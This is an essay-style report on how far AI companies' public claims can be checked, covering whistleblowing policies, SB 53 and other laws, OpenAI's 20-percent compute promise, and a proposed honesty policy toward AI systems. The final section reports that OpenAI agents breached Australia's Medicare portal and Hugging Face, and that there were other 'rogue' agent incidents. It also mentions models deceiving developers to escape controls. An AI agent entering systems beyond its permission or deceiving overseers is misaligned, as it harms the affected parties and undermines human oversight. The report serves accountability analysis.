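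Anthropic published a partial whistleblowing policy in December 2025. It covers breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Policies covering other misconduct remained private. Employees report breaches to the officer responsible for the scaling policy, or to Anthropic's president if the report concerns that officer. In January 2026, AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) still listed xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as not having published their whistleblowing policies. Google maintains that its public code of conduct counts as one. AIWI also wants companies to publish how many reports they receive and what happens to the people who make them, which would be better evidence than the text of a policy.

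Little of the evidence concerns dishonesty itself. The most direct evidence comes from five companies' responses to a survey reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). The survey asked which concerns their whistleblowing policies explicitly cover, and one option was misleading communications about AI capabilities and discrepancies between public claims and internal practice. Anthropic and Google DeepMind ticked that option. OpenAI and xAI did not, and the Chinese developer Z.ai declined to answer the whistleblowing questions. By their own account, then, two leading developers invite employees to report the kind of falsehood that Christiano's proposal is about.

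But neither company had published the policy, so outsiders had to take each company's word for what it said. OpenAI's survey answers also give reason for caution. OpenAI answered that when internal channels fail, it fully protects disclosures to external parties, for which the question gave accredited journalists as an example. It then explained in a note that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies, and its current policy treats leaks to the media as misconduct. OpenAI also acknowledged that its confidentiality clauses could limit some public disclosures, and that it still had mutual non-disparagement agreements with some individuals. Anthropic answered that its agreements contain no clauses that could deter people from disclosing safety concerns.

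Permission also means little if employees expect to be punished for using it. AIWI points out that an internal policy usually creates no enforceable right, since most American technology workers can be dismissed at will under their contracts. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and most of her former colleagues probably can't either, so they have to guess what would happen to them if they objected.

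Some insiders seem pessimistic about what would happen if they raised concerns. One respondent to AIWI's anonymous survey of insiders, quoted in AIWI's *AI Companies*, expected using official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Another felt uncomfortable even asking how the procedures worked. A promise not to fire anyone might therefore fail to reassure such employees, though a few quotations from people who chose to answer don't show how common the fear is.

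### Why companies want confidentiality

Companies have real reasons to limit what employees may disclose. A developer's training methods are very valuable to its rivals, and a description of how its safeguards fail could help people defeat them. According to Transformer, executives also fear that staff would release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing and make the company unmanageable. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. However, Anthropic openly supported the law that California eventually passed.

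People who build AI systems disagree about safety almost daily, and an employee who loses an argument may sincerely describe the outcome as a scandal. In its policy, OpenAI asks employees to consider whether a decision they dislike was well reasoned and properly debated before they conclude that something went wrong. This is reasonable advice, although OpenAI has the most to gain if employees follow it.

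These arguments justify keeping technical details out of the newspapers. They are much weaker against confidential reports to a regulator, and they don't justify hiding the existence of a non-disparagement agreement. They are also weak when the company has raised the subject itself. A rival might learn something about a launch schedule from the length of a safety test, but a company that has announced a length of three months can hardly claim that the true figure is a trade secret.

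### What the law protects

Three legal schemes are most relevant to employees of AI companies in the United States and Europe. One is a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 and Congress had not passed by August 2026. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which gave those protections a better chance of a vote.

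| Scheme | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for dealing with critical safety risks | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of the Act | The state's Attorney General, federal authorities, and people in the company with power to act |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill | Employees; also contractors in the defense-bill version | Breaches of law, and "substantial and specific" dangers to public health, public safety or national security | The government and the company |
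| EU Whistleblower Directive | Current and former employees, contractors, job applicants and others | Breaches of EU law in certain fields | The company and the authorities; the public in limited cases |

According to Sayidali and colleagues, SB 53 counts a danger as catastrophic only if it threatens more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Late amendments also narrowed the group of employees who qualify, Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. In the three-week test example, the testers would probably qualify, but the person in the finance department who knows what the testing cost probably would not. When the law protects fewer insiders, their silence is weaker evidence that a company's statement is true. OpenAI seems to go further than the law requires, since AIWI found no restriction on which employees may use the company's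 anonymous channel.

SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except in good faith, so a qualifying employee who reports such a statement is reporting a breach of the Act. She is protected if she reports that the company lied about how long it tested a model for help with biological weapons, but probably not under SB 53 if the lie was about how long it tested for bad medical advice.

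Under the federal bill, she would not need to identify a broken law, only to reasonably believe there was a substantial and specific danger. The bill would cover a lawful but misleading announcement that concealed such a danger, but not one that concealed only haste, with no sign that the model was dangerous. Current federal protection is spread across separate laws with gaps between them, and it can depend on the order in which she acts. In *Digital Realty*, the Supreme Court ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, does not protect people from retaliation if they have reported only inside their company and not to the SEC.

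The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers reports of violations of the EU's AI Act only from August 2, 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*. Before then, it covered reports about AI companies only in fields such as product safety, consumer protection and privacy. The EU has also opened a secure online tool for reports about AI. Unlike the American schemes, the Directive sometimes protects people who go to the public, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or when there is an imminent danger to the public interest. But it protects only reports of breaches of law, so it doesn't protect an employee who exposes a misleading statement that breaks no law.

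None of the three schemes reliably protects an employee who exposes a lawful deception. The spokesman described earlier truthfully mentioned forty engineers and four months of testing to hide that nobody had tested for cyberattacks. To be protected, a colleague who wanted to correct him would have to show a grave danger or a broken rule, and in America she would have to tell an official. This last requirement makes employees' silence weaker evidence that a company is honest. If she tells the Attorney General and he investigates quietly for a year, the public hears nothing, just as it would if she had nothing to report.

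Congress could also remove some of the existing protection. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft that would suspend state AI laws, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a Senate draft would also override them. The effect on SB 53's whistleblower provisions depends on the final wording. According to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, people close to the Senate negotiations said that an insider, Jacob Coxon, had largely motivated a bipartisan safety bill by resigning from Anthropic.

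Legislators could close the gap by protecting anyone who reports that a company has broken its own published promises. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025) warned California against making protection depend on a breach of company policy, because companies would then have a reason to adopt fewer policies. The comments objected to a limit on protection for people who report dangers, and an additional rule covering broken promises would leave those people no worse off. But it would still give companies a reason to promise less, and to word their promises so vaguely that no employee could show them to be false.

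## Written honesty policies, verifiable claims and legal duties

If a promise is too vague for an employee to show that it is false, nobody else can test it either. Outsiders can catch some falsehoods even if no employee speaks up, as long as the company has made precise claims, has written down when it will not deceive, or answers to a regulator who can demand its records.

### Claims that outsiders can test

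*Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 report by Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors, argues for precise claims. It defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likely truth people can judge from evidence and arguments. The report points out that passengers trust an aircraft maker because of the laws, institutions and technology that keep flying safe, not because of the company's publicity about safety. AI developers had few comparable safeguards to offer.

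The report recommends four institutional mechanisms. Companies can let outside auditors see confidential records and judge whether the company's claims are accurate. They can set up red teams, which look for flaws as an attacker would. They can pay bounties to people who find biases or safety faults, and they can share accounts of accidents with other developers. Only auditing directly targets false statements. Red teams and bounty hunters mostly find faults the company did not know about, which corrects honest mistakes. A company that shares its accidents still decides which ones to share.

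Suppose a developer's safety report makes fifty factual claims, five of them false. An auditor who checks ten at random against the company's records has a 69 percent chance of catching at least one false claim, even if nobody inside volunteers information. If the company chooses the ten, it can reduce that chance to zero. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars whose software recognized an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, uses that scandal to show how hard it is to verify claims about even a narrow technology. He also imagines a laboratory that deceives its auditors by choosing which model to show them.

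Brundage's essay says outsiders should have high confidence that a developer will not cause a catastrophe by accident, that its statements about risks and uses are "complete and accurate", and that it is not planning deliberate harm. Requiring complete statements demands candor as well as honesty. If a developer's plans change, Brundage asks only that others be able to see the change early enough to respond. By his account, no testing of AI models before release had come close to this standard.

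He is encouraged by arms control, in which rival governments have inspected each other's nuclear weapon facilities, and by chemical factories, which inspectors visit without revealing commercial secrets. AI developers also depend on computing power, which inspectors could count. Promises about computing power should therefore be among the easiest to check, but outsiders still cannot check the one OpenAI made in 2023.

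### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date", meaning the processing power of its chips. Ten months later it disbanded the team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it had never received close to that share and that senior managers had routinely refused its requests for extra chips.

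One of Kahn's sources said nobody had ever settled how to calculate the 20 percent. It might have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The table shows the result of each reading, using an invented total of 100,000 secured chips.

| Reading of the promise | Chips in the first year | Total over four years, in chip-years |
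|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| 5% every year | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 1,000 | 20,000 |

Depending on how the promise was read, a team with 1,000 chips in its first year was getting either a twentieth of what the company had promised or exactly what it had promised. Under the last reading, nobody could prove a breach before July 2027.

The words "to date" also limit the commitment to a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's computing power grew tenfold by 2027, the commitment would require only 2 percent of it, even on the most generous reading.

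Five senators left those words out when they wrote to Sam Altman in July 2024. In their letter, published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), they asked whether OpenAI would honor its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of "its computing resources" to AI safety research. NDTV reported that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied that it would. In the reply, OpenAI described the commitment as at least 20 percent of the resources it had secured, for AI safety, "over a multi-year period". It added that the commitment had always been for safety work across the company, not for one team.

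The 2023 announcement partly supports this account. In it, OpenAI offered the computing power for aligning superintelligence, called the new team its "chief basic research bet", and said that many teams would contribute. But OpenAI also described the team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT. If "AI safety" in the reply includes that existing work, OpenAI was counting computing power that it seems to have treated as separate in the announcement.

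Insiders spoke publicly, but they could not settle whether OpenAI had broken its promise. They knew what one team had received, but working out how much went to safety required records for the whole company and a definition of safety that only OpenAI could give.

A checkable promise would have specified the total in chip-hours, a yearly minimum, which kinds of project counted, and which outsider would inspect the usage records. Three years earlier, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* had recommended that at least one developer measure the computing power used in a single project in great detail, to find out whether others could do the same. Such measurements would have shown whether the researchers received their chips, though not whether their research was any good.

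Altman's later answers to the Senate vary in the same way. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-143*, Senator Schatz asks in writing whether OpenAI maintains the voluntary commitments it made under the Biden administration. Altman answers that it "continues to prioritize" safe, secure and transparent development, without saying whether it maintains the commitments. He is more definite about the commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, saying that OpenAI remains committed to fulfilling them and referring to a progress report. In that report, OpenAI (2025) named METR and Apollo Research as outside partners in its risk assessments, so readers can check the claim with them.

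### Rules for when a company will not deceive

A company can make a single claim checkable by wording it precisely. A written honesty policy covers a class of statements, including some the company has not yet thought of making.

Two detailed proposals address making honesty credible to AI systems, which have good reason to doubt even a genuine offer, such as one to pay them for evidence about their own goals. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* sets out rules that a developer (called MAGMA in the draft) could adopt to make such offers believable.

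MAGMA promises not to lie to an AI system, or otherwise intentionally deceive it, in any statement between two special tags. It intends to use the tags rarely, when an AI might distrust a statement and much would be lost as a result. The absence of tags is not meant to suggest deception. Outside the tags, MAGMA promises only not to make deceptive offers of cooperation to versions of a model that don't know about the policy.

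The promise about the tags has two exceptions. Tagged falsehoods may appear in pretraining data, the text a model is trained on first, so that the model learns accurately what people have written about the tags. MAGMA may also test a model with tagged falsehoods if the model has to withstand every possible input and the company cannot filter the tags out. The company must then train that model not to expect tagged statements to be true.

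Under the draft, only designated administrators may use the tags, the security team must stop everyone else from using them, and the team in charge of a model's later training must teach it what they mean. Customers make no promises, so the company filters the tags out of whatever they type.

MAGMA would log every authorized use of the tags and every unauthorized use it knew about. A compliance officer would review the log each quarter and publish a report on whether the company had followed the policy. MAGMA would also encourage whistleblowing about violations and would not remove evidence of them from the text used to train later models. These measures should catch employees who use the tags without permission more reliably than administrators who use them to lie, because the log records that a statement was made but not whether it was true. The officer would presumably also work for the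 company. Forethought suggests in a footnote that the company could sign a contract to pay penalties for violations. Paying those penalties to outsiders would give them a reason to look for violations.

Forethought found it hard to write commitments that a company could be confident of not regretting. If MAGMA promised too much and then broke its word, it would destroy the trust it was trying to build. If it promised too little, its employees might feel free to do anything the policy did not forbid. Forethought proposes that the company hold some clauses more firmly than others and state what it would take to change each. For example, MAGMA declares only a broad intention to compensate AI systems that suffer harm by helping it. The draft strongly recommends that any real policy specify which clauses are firm and how the company could change the rest, but it mostly leaves both questions open.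 This is a serious gap, because the commitments mean little if the company can rewrite them overnight.

The tags develop Redwood Research's idea of an "honesty string", a published string of text that signals honesty. When the string is present, it covers everything the company tells the AI, whereas a pair of tags marks particular statements and so leaves less doubt about which ones the company has vouched for. Redwood also proposes a rule based on subject matter, which needs no marker. The company would list the situations in which it might one day want to negotiate honestly, and would never deceive an AI about those. Redwood concedes that the boundary is vague, because it is hard to say when an invented scenario is too similar to a real offer.

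Several of these clauses would work at least as well for promises to the public. If a named official had to approve every covered statement, a press officer would be less likely to unknowingly deny a fault that a tester had reported, because the official would have reason to ask the tester first. A log would be more useful if the company filed the evidence for each statement when it made the statement, so that an auditor could later compare the two. Forgery is also easier to prevent when the audience is human. Redwood knows of no way for a language model to check a cryptographic proof of identity without outside tools, but people's computers routinely check digital signatures.

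The exceptions would transfer badly to a policy on honesty toward the public. A company has no good reason to test the public with falsehoods it has marked as true, so such a policy could drop that clause. Contractual penalties might transfer best, because customers and investors, unlike AI systems, can go to court. Forethought notes that no law prevents anyone from defrauding AI systems.

### What the law requires companies to disclose

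The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Its strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Their frameworks must explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

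The Act bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. Good faith is a defense only if the statement was also reasonable in the circumstances, so the Act could apply even to managers who have convinced themselves that three weeks of testing was enough. Because the ban covers misleading statements as well as false ones, it could also apply to the spokesman who mentioned forty engineers to hide that none of them had looked at cyberattacks, if those attacks were potentially catastrophic.

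A ban on false statements alone would encourage companies to say less, since a company that never mentions catastrophic risk cannot mislead anyone about it. The duty to publish a framework prevents complete silence, but each company writes its own and can keep it bland.

Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A company that gained $10 million from a single lie would keep $9 million after paying the full penalty, unless customers or investors also punished it. An earlier committee analysis describes a requirement for annual outside audits from 2030, which the final Act lacks.

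New York's RAISE Act similarly requires a transparency report for each new model and prohibits false or misleading statements, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Enforcement begins in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, as Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

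Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Because the audits are annual, they don't depend on a tip or a scandal. An auditor could discover that a company had tested a model for three weeks after publicly claiming three months, if the audit included comparing public statements with internal records and the auditor chose which statements to check.

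The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can already demand internal records. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

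An FTC inquiry changes an employee's position, even though it is not a finding that anyone lied. She no longer has to volunteer what she knows, and a deliberate lie under oath is a crime. Unlike California's ban, the FTC's power is not limited to catastrophic risk, so it could cover a false claim about how long a company tested a chatbot for bad medical advice. The agency also does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead. But the FTC focuses on consumers, so its rules would be harder to apply to a false assurance that only a rival developer relied on.

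### Late disclosure and false statements

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

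If OpenAI knew of the breach in June, its silence was a serious failure of candor. But a ban on false statements covers only what a company says. It would apply if, for example, OpenAI had told an official in July that its agents had entered no government systems.

How serious the delay is depends on when OpenAI found out. By October 16 the company had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). That record is consistent with OpenAI having discovered old incidents while reviewing its logs, or having known about them and waited to disclose them.

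Members of Congress tried to establish the same point about the breach of Hugging Face. In a letter from Representative Casar's office (2026), they asked when OpenAI had first learned of it, whether OpenAI had noticed it before Hugging Face did, and when OpenAI had first contacted Hugging Face. Casar complained in a follow-up letter that OpenAI was unwilling to provide this information.

A duty to report directly prohibits silence, but California's would probably not have covered the Medicare breach. SB 53 counts an incident as critical if it involves death or injury, if a catastrophic risk has caused harm, or if a model deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A breach with minor effects probably meets none of these conditions. Even if it did, OpenAI would have had to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services, not to Australia.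 The Act exempts such reports from public records requests, and the public will see only an annual summary, starting in 2027, with the companies' identities removed.

A reporting period can also start late. California gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, but only 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. In New York, the governor's signing memo described a deadline of 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to the text reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Under that wording, a company could take three months to decide whether an incident had occurred and still report on time. An auditor could expose the delay by comparing the date of the first internal alarm with the date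 of the report.
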